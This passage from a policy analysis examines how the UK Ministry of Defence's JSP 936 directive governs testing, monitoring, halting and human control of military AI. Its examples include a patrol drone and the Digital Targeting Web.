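These figures are for a single drone. With a fleet of 50, a failure rate of 1 per cent would mean an attack on a civilian boat every two years.

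One failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. The team would need about 475 trials in total, with no further failures, to get back to 1 per cent. If the engineers fixed the fault instead, that would change the system, and a cautious reviewer would start the count again.

The formula assumes that the trials represent real use. If the drone spends a tenth of its time in heavy rain, which always blocks the abort signal, the command could pass 300 trials in fine weather and still fail 10 per cent of the time in service, ten times the supposed upper bound. JSP 936 guards against this by requiring tests across the whole operational design domain, including its boundaries and realistic edge cases. But if the team divides 300 trials equally among ten sets of conditions, it has only 30 in heavy rain. Even if all 30 succeed, the upper bound on the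 failure rate in that weather is still 10 per cent.

Some AI makes representative trials harder to run. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) discusses agentic AI, which is software that pursues a goal through a series of its own actions. Such software challenges several assumptions behind ordinary testing, including that a system will behave the same way each time and that old test results remain valid. If the drone's software changes every month, the team may never complete 3,000 trials of any one version.

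The team also has to decide what a trial includes. An officer can stop a wrong attack only if she notices the mistake, she decides in time, the radio transmits her order, and the missile responds to it. If each of these four steps works 99 per cent of the time, the whole sequence works about 96 per cent of the time (0.99⁴). A trial in which an instructor tells the officer when to press the button tests only the last two steps. A better trial would show her a fishing boat that the drone had labelled as hostile, among many correct labels, and measure whether she objected.

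Hundreds of trials with real missiles would be expensive, so the team would probably run most trials in simulation. JSP 936 allows this but requires the team to analyse and mitigate the differences between the test environment and the final system. For the abort command, the team could use a few dozen live trials to check whether the simulated radio fails as often as the real one.

A team can also argue that its AI is no riskier than whatever it replaces. If the crews of armed patrol boats wrongly fired on one boat in 5,000, then to show from trials alone that the drone was at least as good, its team would need about 15,000 encounters without a mistake. The team would also need a reliable error rate for the crews, which the Ministry may not have. Even a fair comparison of mistakes could miss the important fact that a gunner can stop if she realises she is firing at fishermen.

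### Who has to check the evidence

The senior leaders responsible for a system must review its ethical risks, take expert advice and keep evidence of their decisions. Each project must also identify its RAISO, who must ensure that all the AI projects she is responsible for have "appropriate assurance" and that teams identify and manage any trade-off between ethical risk and military effectiveness. When a system passes from one organisation to another, the new RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it.

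That last duty suggests that a RAISO should know whether the drone's abort command works. But in the 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence said that RAISOs do not test or certify AI and are not responsible for "system-level assurance". It called the role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". A RAISO could therefore accept a drone based on a summary from the people who built it. To do the job properly, she would at least need to ask how many times they had tried the abort command and in what conditions.

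The boards of the Ministry's major organisations must send the Second Permanent Secretary a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance every year, with auditable evidence. Because the statement covers the organisation as a whole, a board could truthfully report good training and clear procedures even if the abort command on one of its drones failed in rain.

The Ministry of Defence recommends, but does not require, that large or ethically risky projects have an ethics manager and some form of "Independent Ethics Assurance". The ethics manager may also hold another post, for instance in quality or safety, if she can show that she is competent and independent enough. JSP 936 does not require anyone to confirm that the system can be stopped.

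### The legal review of new weapons

An armed drone also needs a legal review, whatever its ethical rating. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol, so this duty is legally binding and the Ministry cannot tailor it.

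JSP 936 contains little about these reviews beyond the duties to take legal advice and supply evidence. If the drone can be used lawfully only with certain controls, the team must explain those controls clearly to the people concerned. An operator would need to know, for example, that the lawyers had approved the drone only for a zone without ferries.

The lawyers have a reason to ask about a stop control. Under Article 57 of the same protocol, those responsible for an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it stated that this duty extends only to people with the authority and "practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. If an officer's drone is flying towards a fishing boat and has no abort command, she has no practical possibility of stopping it, so on the British view the duty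 does not apply to her.

The British view is reasonable for an artillery shell, which nobody can call back. It is harder to defend for a drone that flies for 20 minutes, because its designers could have given the officer a way to comply and chose not to. The law still requires commanders to take feasible precautions when they plan an attack and choose a weapon, which may mean not using a drone they cannot stop near civilians. A legal review could limit where the drone may fly or lead the team to add an abort command, but it might do neither.

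### When a team cannot comply

Teams may tailor JSP 936 where their AI cannot meet a requirement. For example, the directive requires them to document the source of all of a system's training data. A team that builds a planning assistant on a commercial language model may be unable to do this, because the supplier trained the model on billions of web pages and has not disclosed which ones.

The team must then manage risks such as somebody having planted material in the training data to make the model give bad advice in certain situations. It might do extra testing and restrict the assistant to routine planning. Part 1 does not specify who must agree to the departure, but the additional risk becomes part of the project's ethical risk management, so the decision presumably falls to whoever approves the project. That person again relies on an estimate of how well the extra safeguards will work.

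Tailoring is for requirements that the nature of the AI makes impossible to meet, whereas the cover note's "aiming point" wording also helps teams that could comply but aren't ready. A reviewer should be suspicious if a team cites the cover note but has no date for complying, or if it claims a test is impossible when it is only expensive.

The Ministry of Defence uses the term "assurance risk" for the danger that the assurance process itself will fall short because the AI is too complex, too unpredictable or changes too much for anyone to be confident in the evidence. JSP 936 states that this risk will be too great in some applications, and that in those cases "AI must not be adopted".

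Suppose the armed drone keeps learning during its patrols, so that it behaves differently every week. The team might reduce the assurance risk by freezing the software and testing one version thoroughly. But if the drone works only when it keeps learning and the team cannot show that the learning is safe, the team must not use AI for that task.

The rule is strong, but it sets no threshold, and JSP 936 does not name the person who applies it. The people best placed to recognise excessive assurance risk may be engineers who have spent years on the project. The recommended practice for AI components that carry major risk or worse could help. The team should record why it chose AI over existing technology and have the reasons agreed at a suitable level. Without that record, a reviewer has grounds to doubt that anyone seriously considered rejecting AI.

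### How the process works in practice

In its October 2025 report *Laying the Groundwork*, the Ministry of Defence summarised the first annual statements from its organisations. It listed 17 organisations with a RAISO, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. Most of the organisations had a good understanding of where they used AI, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. A minority reported not yet using AI.

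The Ministry said its implementation of responsible AI was at a "formative stage". A shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people was the main problem reported in every statement. Turning the policy into practical guidance for particular uses of AI was still "an ongoing task". Organisations also wanted more consistent contract terms.

The Ministry nonetheless concluded that governance matched the level of AI activity, and that local ways of managing ethical risk varied but were appropriate. It is hard to be so confident when every organisation lacks people who can judge the evidence. The report is also based on what the organisations wrote about themselves. It leaves out how many systems received each risk rating, how many teams tailored the directive and whether anyone refused a project. It ends with a promise to act on "the report's recommendations", but the published version does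 not list them.

The shortage extends beyond the Ministry. In a January 2026 briefing paper on AI assurance in national security, defence and policing, Imperial College London noted that several factors limit the supply of and demand for assurance services. A Ministry team without its own experts may therefore struggle to hire outside experts.

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow carried out a structured, interpretive review of the requirements in Part 1 of the directive, JSP 936, and grouped the practical difficulties into eight areas. The first is the adequacy of evidence and argument, according to the start of the abstract, which PulseAugur quotes in *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*. PulseAugur's automated summary of the study also mentions the management of evidence, human interaction with AI, and ethics. According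 to that summary, Cockburn and Farrow concluded that JSP 936 is a foundation for governance but needs better methods, guidance and organisational skills to work well.

Reviewing the text can show where teams are likely to struggle, but not how often they do or how they cope. The study's first area does fit the problem with the abort command. JSP 936 requires evidence to match the risk but sets no numbers, so one team could accept 30 trials for an armed drone while another insists on 3,000.

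Teams can record such choices using templates in the Defence AI Centre's AI Practitioner's Handbook. According to Whittaker, these include "model cards", short documents on what an AI model is for, how well it performs and where it is weak. "System cards" cover the wider system in which the model works. An abort command belongs on the system card because it depends on the radio, the missile and the officer as well as the software. An approving official would learn much more from an entry such as "300 trials, none in heavy rain, no failures" than from "abort command fitted".

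The handbook also sets out who should pass problems to whom, from developers up to RAISOs, and treats assurance as a cycle that teams repeat. Repeated assurance may be difficult to fit into the way the Ministry buys equipment. According to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, AI still goes through an acquisition process designed for physical platforms such as ships and vehicles, though recent reforms have added a faster route. Unlike a ship's hull, which changes little in the year after its trials, an AI model may become less accurate in that time because its surroundings have changed.

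The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* describes a pilot platform on which suppliers can test their models against military tasks. This may make more testing possible, and such tests could show how often a model mistakes fishing boats for attackers. The team would still have to test the complete weapon with people operating it to find out whether an officer could stop an attack resulting from such a mistake.

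Outside scrutiny has weakened. According to a Ministry of Defence report, the AI Ethics Advisory Panel had met ten times by October 2025, and its work included reviewing draft policies and real cases. The panel was advisory, so it could not have blocked a drone that lacked a working abort command, but its members could ask hard questions about it. The report acknowledged that the Ministry needed outside challenge to identify its blind spots and avoid complacency. The panel reportedly met for the last time in December 2025, and its successor had still not met by November 2026.

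## Monitoring a system in service and taking it out of use

A system that passed its trials can still go wrong in service. The clearest duty to stop in JSP 936 is in paragraph 91, where the Ministry of Defence requires organisations to halt the deployment or development of AI that presents "unacceptable negative ethical risks". For example, if a system in operation is found to be behaving outside "the acceptable bounds", the organisation must take it out of use until somebody has reviewed it.

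Both sentences contain "must", and tailoring offers little escape, because any squadron can leave a drone in its hangar. The difficulty lies in how much the paragraph leaves open:

| Question | What paragraph 91 states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt? | Significant harm is imminent, severe harm is occurring, a catastrophic risk is present, or behaviour is outside acceptable bounds | How bad "significant" and "severe" are, and where the bounds lie |
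| What has to stop? | Deployment or development | Whether to stop one machine, every machine with the same software, or only the AI function |
| Who decides? | Nothing | Whether the operator, her commander, the duty holder or someone more senior gives the order |
| How fast? | The halt comes before the review | Any deadline |
| How? | "In a safe manner" | What is safe for a particular system |
| When can the system return? | When people can manage the risks sufficiently, and after a review "at the appropriate level" | Who reviews it, and whether they must know the cause |

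### Applying paragraph 91 to the patrol drone

Imminent harm is enough, so a commander need not wait for a casualty. The example about acceptable bounds seems to set an even lower threshold. If the unarmed drone strays 200 metres outside its zone over empty sea, it endangers nobody but has still broken one of its limits. Grounding it is the safer course, although the commander could argue that the example only illustrates the sentence before it and so applies only to serious risks. The example has its own "must", and a drone that crosses one boundary may cross another.

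The bounds can also be ethical. A drone that stays inside its zone could still be outside its ethical bounds if it mostly follows boats with foreign crews. Paragraph 91 does not define the bounds, so a team should write them down before deployment, using the limits, performance targets and operational design domain (ODD) it already has to define.

The policy makes no exception for combat, although the word "unacceptable" may allow one when stopping a system would be more dangerous than letting it run, as with a ship's gun during a missile attack.

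The RAISO is unlikely to give the order to halt a system. In its 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence said that RAISOs are not responsible for "direct operational deployment" and that organisations manage most risks locally. The decision therefore probably falls to the commanding officer or the duty holder. An operator may see the problem first, but JSP 936 does not explicitly authorise operators to halt a system, so that authority would have to come from their unit's own orders.

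Halting a system in a "safe manner" may mean waiting. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 212135*, an entry based on unofficial sources, describes how a Watchkeeper, an Army surveillance drone, crashed in 2018. The drone had abandoned a landing and was climbing away automatically when a manual override led to a loss of control. A commander who wants to ground the patrol drone might do better to let it finish landing.

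She must also decide how many drones to ground. The armed forces grounded the whole Wildcat helicopter fleet after a routine inspection found a potential fault on one aircraft, according to Forces News' *Royal Navy Wildcat helicopter fleet back action after temporary grounding*. The case for grounding a whole fleet is stronger when the fault is in software, because every drone that runs the same version has the same flaw.

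The approval levels are a natural guide to who should review the drone's return. Following them could mean that the official who accepted the risk also judges whether she was right to accept it. Paragraph 91 does not require an independent reviewer.

### Does a duty to halt require the means to halt?

An organisation cannot halt a system while severe harm is "actually occurring" unless it has a way to do so. Suppose the armed drone could fly for 20 hours, could not be recalled, and attacked a fishing boat in its first hour, with three missiles left afterwards. Its commander would have a duty to halt the deployment but no way to do so for 19 hours. JSP 936 applies from the start of a project, so the designers should have known about this duty and given her the means to carry it out.

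The wording favours a narrower reading. Paragraph 91 requires "deployment or development" to stop, and both are things an organisation does. It can end a deployment by sending up no more drones. Taking a system out of use "until reviewed" also describes an administrative decision. The paragraph comes straight after the table of approval levels, among the rules on managing risk, and the chapter on requirements and design has no matching clause about a stop control. On this reading, a squadron could comply by grounding its fleet the next morning, and the paragraph gives nobody the power to interrupt an attack.

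The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), a notice from the Ministry's own aviation regulator, supports the narrower reading. It discusses adaptive AI, which adjusts its behaviour as it runs. If an uncrewed aircraft without full certification relied on such AI for safety, there would probably be a gap in the evidence, and closing it "may require" technical measures such as "manual overrides and 'kill' switches", operational measures, or both. The notice refers repeatedly to JSP 936, and the regulator is unlikely to have presented a kill switch as one option among several if it had thought that paragraph 91 already required a means of halting every system. The notice is only guidance and covers only air systems, but it comes closer to naming a stop control than JSP 936 does.

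The narrower reading fits the text better, but it becomes harder to defend the longer a system runs by itself. With a missile that flies for 20 seconds, grounding the rest of the stock is all anyone could do. With a drone that flies for 20 hours, an order to halt might have no effect for most of a day. Taking continuously running software out of use means disconnecting it or switching it off, so for that kind of system the duty does require a working means of deactivation.

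### Finding out that something is wrong

The duty to take a system out of use begins only when somebody has found a problem with it. JSP 936 therefore requires teams to monitor the system's surroundings and its performance.

Under paragraph 179, they must monitor the operational environment at a "contextually appropriate rate" to make sure the system stays within its ODD. For the patrol drone, that includes fog, waves and slower changes. If holidaymakers bring paddleboards to the bay in July and the drone's training data contained none, the drone is outside its ODD even in perfect weather.

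Paragraph 180 requires teams to monitor the AI's performance at "an appropriate rate". This is harder, because the drone's own records look much the same whether it followed the right boat or the wrong one. Somebody has to compare the recordings with what the boats really were. Suppose the error rate rises from one boat in 1,000 to one in 100, and an analyst reviews 20 recordings a day. The chance that a day's sample contains any mistake is

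1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

She would need about 300 recordings, or 15 days, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The fault could therefore last two weeks even if everyone followed the monitoring plan. JSP 936 recommends that a subject expert make additional checks when AI supports important or risky decisions, which would shorten that time.

People affected by an AI system, such as a fishing crew, may know that something has gone wrong before the analyst does. Where AI may affect people's wellbeing, the Ministry of Defence requires clearly signposted ways for them to seek redress, and a complaint that reached the operators quickly could warn them with little extra effort. This depends on the Ministry wanting to hear about harm. In *Autonomous military targeting*, an article for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the Ministry's failure to record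 harm to civilians. Without such records, operators cannot use that harm as a trigger for halting a system.

Staff may also be reluctant to pass on bad news. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists "institutional pressure to avoid challenging flawed AI outputs" among the dangers of military AI, along with drift, the gradual change in a system's behaviour after deployment. The Military Aviation Authority calls for monitoring that looks for "counter-evidence" of safety, which would help overcome this reluctance. An analyst told to do this would search for boats the drone got wrong instead of counting those it got right.

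Paragraph 181 requires procedures for continued assurance if a team intends to modify its AI while it is in service. After an update, the team must test the old behaviour as well as the new, because a model that has learned to recognise paddleboards may have become worse at recognising trawlers. The Military Aviation Authority recommends that early machine-learning models in aircraft stay fixed once in use, which avoids part of this problem.

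In paragraph 129, the Ministry calls it "essential" that training prepare people for "reversionary ways of working", meaning doing the job without the AI after a halt. It uses neither "must" nor "should", so it is unclear whether this training is compulsory, although appropriate training in general is. The training directly affects whether anyone will order a halt. If the base has sold its patrol boats and its lookouts are out of practice, grounding the drones leaves the harbour unguarded, so the commander has a strong reason to decide that the drones' behaviour is acceptable.

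None of these paragraphs sets a figure for an "appropriate" rate of monitoring. Rules for AI commonly omit such figures. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of 37 British and EU documents on assurance in public services, found that the documents call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to suppliers and public bodies. CSIS points out that the Ministry has not yet turned the duty to monitor into contract terms. A supplier might therefore not be obliged to provide the data needed for monitoring. CSIS also found no set process for using results from the Ministry's AI Model Arena as the baseline for monitoring in service.

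### How much happens before a halt takes effect

A team can choose a rate of monitoring by working out how much the system would do before a halt took effect. The number of outputs is

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃),

where r is the rate of output, t₁ is the time taken to detect the fault, t₂ the time to decide, and t₃ the time for the halt to take effect.

Suppose the base has software that labels boats in camera pictures, issuing ten labels a minute, and it develops a fault just after an hourly check. Staff detect the fault at the next check, 60 minutes later. An officer then takes 15 minutes to decide to disconnect the software, and a technician takes five to do it. In those 80 minutes the software issues 800 labels. With checks every five minutes, the delay would fall to 25 minutes and the number of labels to 250.

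| Arrangement | Detect | Decide | Take effect | Most labels issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly checks | 60 min | 15 min | 5 min | 800 |
| Checks every 5 minutes | 5 min | 15 min | 5 min | 250 |
| Instant alarm | 0 min | 15 min | 5 min | 200 |
| Checks every 5 minutes, operator may halt first and consult later | 5 min | 1 min | 5 min | 110 |

These figures are maximums. A fault is equally likely to begin at any time between checks, so the average is 500 labels with hourly checks and 225 with five-minute checks. Not every label will be wrong. If the fault affects one label in 20, about 40 of the 800 would be wrong.

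Checking more often helps a great deal at first, but even an instant alarm leaves 200 labels. Once checks are frequent, the team gains more by letting the operator halt the software on her own authority. She may sometimes do so for no good reason, but this does little harm if her colleagues can label the pictures themselves for an hour.

The calculation also assumes that a check always finds the fault. If each check had only a 50% chance of finding it, two checks would be needed on average. A fault that began just after an hourly check would then go unnoticed for an average of 120 minutes, and the software would issue an average of 1,400 labels before it stopped. With checks every five minutes, it would issue an average of 300.

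The team can turn the formula round to find the longest acceptable interval between checks:

t₁ ≤ N/r − t₂ − t₃.

If the base can tolerate 300 doubtful labels, the interval is 30 − 15 − 5, or ten minutes. If it can tolerate only 100, the interval is 10 − 15 − 5, or minus ten minutes, so no schedule of checks would keep the number within that limit. The team would have to decide faster, slow the software down or have a person approve each label.

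After a halt, somebody still has to trace who received the labels already issued and what those people did as a result, and paragraph 91 does not mention this work.

Monitoring of this kind comes too late when a system's actions are rare but lethal. If the armed drone attacks one boat a month, and one month that boat is a fishing boat, checking the drone's record every five minutes will not save the crew. Only an approval step, an abort command or preset limits could prevent the attack.

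### The grounding of Watchkeeper

There appears to be no public case of the Ministry taking a system out of use because of how its AI behaved. The nearest precedent is the 2017 grounding of the Watchkeeper drone, seven years before JSP 936. Watchkeeper could take off and land automatically, but it was grounded after crashes, for reasons unrelated to machine learning.

One Watchkeeper crashed on 3 February 2017 and another on 24 March, both while flying from an airport in west Wales. TWZ's *The UK has spent nearly 15 years developing Watchkeeper drones* reports that the March crash grounded the entire fleet until June, when new evidence allowed flights to resume, but only under an experimental permit. In The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017), the Ministry said it paused flying "for a short period" and resumed trials in early July.

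The official inquiry took much longer. Its report, the Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK043) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019), came out almost two years after the drones had started flying again. Under its terms of reference, the inquiry's president had to report any continuing hazard "without delay", so urgent findings did not have to wait for publication.

Even so, people evidently still had a lot to learn when the flights resumed. Janes reported that Lieutenant General Richard Felton, a former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised both the manufacturer and the Ministry for "not fully understanding how the Watchkeeper works" and for making too little use of data. Paragraph 91 would not necessarily have kept the fleet grounded, since it calls for risks to be sufficiently manageable, not for the fault to be fully explained. Watchkeeper stayed in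 service after the grounding, and Pollard (2026) told Parliament in *Watchkeeper WK450* that it would remain so until March 2027.

The lack of a public AI case could mean that no system has misbehaved badly enough, that nobody noticed, or that the Ministry kept the matter private. The Ministry may not have the records to tell which. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) describes a Freedom of Information response showing that the Ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces for them. Policy documents are very different from weapons, but without a count of where AI is used in them, the Ministry will struggle to know how many errors it has caused.

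### Reporting incidents

Part 1 of JSP 936 contains no specific duty to report an AI incident. It refers staff to an internal policy on reporting ethical concerns and says planners should decide how they will report on performance. The unpublished guidance in Part 2 may require more.

In its 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence described local "Responsible AI Officers", whose work includes "reporting AI incidents", as a model for success, but it did not require every unit to appoint one. *Principles into Practice*, a non-binding training card for defence teams, treats reporting malfunctions and acting on the reports as part of monitoring. By contrast, the Australian Government's *Statement 39* requires agencies to define how they handle AI incidents, give each a severity level, look for root causes and keep detailed logs.

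British military aviation already has a reporting system, with a standard form called the Defence Aviation Safety Occurrence Report, but the system may miss mistakes peculiar to AI. In the Watchkeeper inquiry, the Defence Safety Authority defined an incident as an air safety event, short of an accident, that damages an aircraft, injures someone or otherwise compromises air safety. Under that definition, a patrol drone clipping a mast would be an incident, but a drone following the wrong boat for an hour without a flying error might not be, even though its behaviour was outside acceptable bounds.

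### Records an auditor should ask for

The system card from the AI Practitioner's Handbook is a good starting point for an auditor, since Whittaker reports that it is meant to be a "single source of truth" about the system's risks. But the card is a summary, so the auditor also needs records that people made at the time.

| Record | What the auditor should check |
|---|---|
| Acceptable bounds | Did the team set limits, performance targets and the ODD before deployment, and who has changed them since? |
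| Monitoring plan and log | How did the team choose the interval between checks, and how many checks did staff miss? |
| Authority to halt | Who could order a halt on each shift, including at three in the morning? |
| Halt drills | How long did detection, decision and disconnection take in practice? |
| Software versions | Did the team test old and new behaviour after every update? |
| Training | When did staff last do the job without the AI? |
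| Mistakes and complaints | Does the log include harmless errors, such as following the wrong boat? |
| Each halt | When did someone notice the problem, give the order and confirm that the system had stopped? Who received its outputs in the meantime? |
| Each return to use | Who reviewed the system, on what evidence and with what new limits? |

If the log of mistakes is empty, the auditor should choose a few dozen of the drone's recordings at random and look for some.

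## Stopping a networked targeting system built by outside suppliers

The Digital Targeting Web is the Ministry's programme to link sensors, decision-makers and weapons in one network, so that one unit can attack a target that another has found. Stopping the Web is harder than grounding a faulty patrol drone, because its parts belong to different services, dozens of companies write its software, and a mistake in one part can reach the others before anybody notices.

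### What the Web links and what it costs

POST, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, divides the Digital Targeting Web into three kinds of component. Sensors such as radars and drones detect possible threats. "Deciders" analyse the information and choose a response. "Effectors", which include guns, missiles and jets, carry it out. Data will travel between them over the Digital Backbone, a separate programme of shared networks and cloud computing. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI (the Royal United Services Institute), calls the Web a "broad conceptual framing" rather than a single system or technology.

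The Ministry of Defence's *UK to deliver pioneering battlefield system and bolster cyber warfare capabilities* announced the Web in May 2025, with more than £1 billion in funding. The government promised a basic version in 2026 and delivery in 2027. The Ministry's *The Defence Investment Plan*, published in June 2026, allocates £1.8 billion to the Web and £5.5 billion to the Backbone up to 2029/30. The two programmes are due to receive at least £17 billion more between 2030 and 2035, and the Ministry does not expect the Web to reach full operating capability until then. New components will therefore be added for years, and a shutdown procedure that covers the whole system in 2027 could miss a component added in 2028.

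Part of the targeting system already works. According to *UK DIP 2026* (Rozouvan, 2026), the UK Commando Force tested the first version in Norway, and an officer in charge promised an "incremental uplift" by the end of 2026.

The Army's contribution is Project Asgard, which uses AI to connect sensors with artillery, tanks, rockets and soldiers. According to Drone Wars UK, its aim is to make the Army "ten times more lethal". The Army took a prototype to an exercise in Estonia in 2025 and used Asgard with the Web in another exercise in May 2026. Asgard's software identifies targets, ranks them and suggests weapons to destroy them. Drone Wars UK's *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* quotes Janes as saying that this work, which once took hours or even days, now takes "seconds or minutes".

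### From radar to gun

POST uses the example of a suspected enemy tank to illustrate the Web. A ground radar detects the tank, and the network alerts a commander that a reconnaissance drone is close enough to check. The drone confirms the tank's position. Software then matches the target to the best weapon nearby, which might be a howitzer, an armed drone or a friendly tank.

Suppose that the "tank" is an excavator with its arm stretched out in front. In principle, people could intervene at six points:

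| Point in the chain | What a person could do | What would carry on |
|---|---|---|
| The radar reports a suspected tank | Decline to send the drone | The radar report, which other headquarters may act on |
| The drone's software labels the object a tank | Reject the label | Copies of the label in other units' systems |
| Matching software proposes a howitzer | Reject the recommendation | The target entry, for which the software may propose another weapon |
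| The commander orders an attack | Cancel the order, or call back an armed drone | Any shell already in the air |
| Staff suspect the labelling software | Disconnect that software | Its earlier labels, and all the sensors and weapons |
| Errors appear in several places | Shut down the network | Weapons in flight, and units acting on stored data |

Rejecting a recommendation is the least disruptive of these ways to stop the system, but it may prevent less than the commander thinks. If she refuses to use one howitzer against the excavator, the software could offer the same target to the next battery unless her refusal also marks it as civilian for other users. Allies complicate this further because the Ministry wants the Web to send British targeting data directly to allied weapons. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) warn in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a RUSI paper from August,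 that an ally's unconnected system might approve a target that British staff had identified as too dangerous to civilians.

Disengagement, or halting the attack, is more useful with some weapons than others. A commander cannot stop a shell during the minute it might take to land. An armed drone that takes ten minutes to arrive leaves time for someone to look at the picture again and halt the attack, provided the drone accepts a recall order. The software that matches weapons to targets could select a recallable weapon when the target's label is doubtful.

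Disconnecting the labelling software deactivates one function and leaves the rest of the Web available. People would then have to label pictures themselves and find every label the software had issued since the fault began. The Ministry of Defence's *The Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026), a brief for potential suppliers, calls for "immutable audit trails". A permanent record of who received each label would make the labels much quicker to find.

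A complete shutdown would be the most drastic way to stop the system and in some ways the least effective. The Ministry wants units at the front to keep working when the enemy jams their communications, so they are to store data locally and synchronise it when the link returns. This would also let them carry on after headquarters had switched off the network. They might still hold the excavator's coordinates and have no way to learn that it was an excavator. A brigade would also lose warnings of incoming drones and information about where neighbouring friendly units are.

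A network shutdown also cannot stop a weapon that no longer receives commands. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by drones that were completely beyond their operators' control. Their software was searching for fuel canisters near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing them all. Once the drones were in the air, only limits built into them could have prevented those deaths.

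### Getting a cancellation to everyone

A cancelled target is a message, and it has to reach every unit that received the original. Suppose that 12 units have the excavator in their systems and each has a 90 per cent chance of being in contact at a given moment. If their links fail independently, the chance that all 12 receive a cancellation straight away is

0.9¹² ≈ 28 per cent.

The Challenge Book asks for "store-and-forward" delivery, in which the network holds data for a disconnected unit and sends it later. A battery that reconnects after half an hour might then receive the original target first and fire before the cancellation arrives. The Ministry already wants the Web to send the most urgent data first when bandwidth is short, and it could give cancellations the highest priority.

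Another protection is to make target entries expire. If the excavator's entry lapsed after ten minutes unless someone renewed it, a disconnected battery would drop the target without needing a message. Little would be lost with moving targets, because a tank driving at 20 kilometres an hour travels more than three kilometres in ten minutes, and its old coordinates are then of little use. The rule would be more of a nuisance for a fixed headquarters or a bridge, so the time limit should vary with the target.

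Someone must also have the authority to order the larger stops, but paragraph 91 of JSP 936 does not specify who. The Cyber & Specialist Operations Command and the National Armaments Director Group lead the Web, and the Challenge Book describes a "decentralised operating model". *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, a November 2026 RUSI paper by Noah Sylvia, judges that the programme has strong foundations but recommends giving its leaders more authority to align organisations and budgets. Leaders who struggle to align the services' budgets may also struggle to make all the services disconnect a faulty component at once.

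### When two sensors make the same mistake

The drone in POST's example is there to check the radar, and how much safety it adds depends on whether it can make the same error as the radar.

Suppose the software that classifies radar reports wrongly labels one object in 100 as a tank, and the drone's software does the same. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong about one object in 10,000. But if a supplier trained both on similar pictures, and the drone's software repeats half of the radar software's mistakes, both will be wrong about one in 200. Tollast and colleagues mention a European general who wanted to identify 3,000 targets a day. At that rate, the commander would see a wrong target marked "confirmed by two sensors" about once every three days if the errors were independent, but 15 times a day if they were shared.

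JSP 936 requires teams to consider failures that spread between systems, but it does not specify how far through a network a team must trace those failures. If the network keeps growing, the team would have to repeat this work, because each new connection could let an existing error spread further.

In the Challenge Book, the Ministry asks for "continuous autonomous reviews" of updates, so that a duty holder can understand new risks without "long and process driven assurance". Automated tests could rerun thousands of old cases overnight, which human reviewers could not do. But they are less likely to find a danger that nobody has thought of, and the duty holder would be relying on software to judge whether the system is reliable. At the least, she could require a person to retest the recall and disconnection controls after any update that affects them.

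### "Automation by default, human by exception"

In March 2026 the Ministry's Defence Targeting Enterprise presented slides about the Web to industry. Tollast and colleagues quote two of the slides' "strategic principles": "automation by default, human by exception" and "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it". The slides also included a goal of the form "XX targets in XX time".

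The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on the slides on 13 November 2026, and its version of the phrase reportedly begins with "autonomous". The difference matters because in JSP 936 only an autonomous system chooses its own course of action. A network that chooses targets by itself and involves a person only in unusual cases would be much more alarming than one that automatically forwards every radar report to headquarters.

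Tollast and colleagues object most strongly to the principle about tempo. They say it "fundamentally misunderstands the purpose of safeguards", which by their nature add steps and therefore time. They compare the principle to expecting friction to speed up a moving object. Their criticism is unlikely to stem from hostility to the defence industry, since Fujitsu, Leonardo, Systematic and Thales supported their project.

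The principle is reasonable to the extent that early legal and technical work can save time later. A legal adviser who settles in advance which buildings are off limits avoids an argument during the battle, and good testing lets officers spend less time doubting sound recommendations. The Ministry made a related point in the cover note to JSP 936, arguing that considering ethics early helps teams anticipate obstacles. But the slide goes too far by saying "must" and ruling out constraint. If a check shows that a supposed tank is an excavator, the attack should stop, even if that slows the tempo. JSP 936 also requires organisations to halt AI that behaves unacceptably and forbids them to adopt AI where the assurance risk is too great, and following these rules cannot always accelerate tempo.

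"Human by exception" is harder to judge against the directive's demand for meaningful human control, because the Ministry accepts limits set beforehand as a form of control. A commander could let the Web attack tanks automatically in an empty training area but require her own approval near a village. She would be involved by exception, and the team might still comply if it had analysed each function and recorded who controlled what. The slide's default still differs from that of the 2022 policy, which was teams of people and machines. The slide also does not specify who recognises an exception. If the software selects which cases a person reviews, no one will review an excavator that it misidentifies with high confidence.

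The Ministry of Defence's public brief to suppliers, released in the same month as the industry day, is more cautious but not entirely clear. One of its guiding principles is "Assume automation; prove trust". In its example of a future conflict, human operators "validate AI outputs" and make sure they comply with the rules of engagement. The brief also requires humans to stay "in the loop, augmenting decision making rather than taking the decisions". Read literally, this means the machine takes the decisions. The Ministry probably meant that AI should augment human decisions, since people check the AI in the example, but suppliers should not have to infer this.

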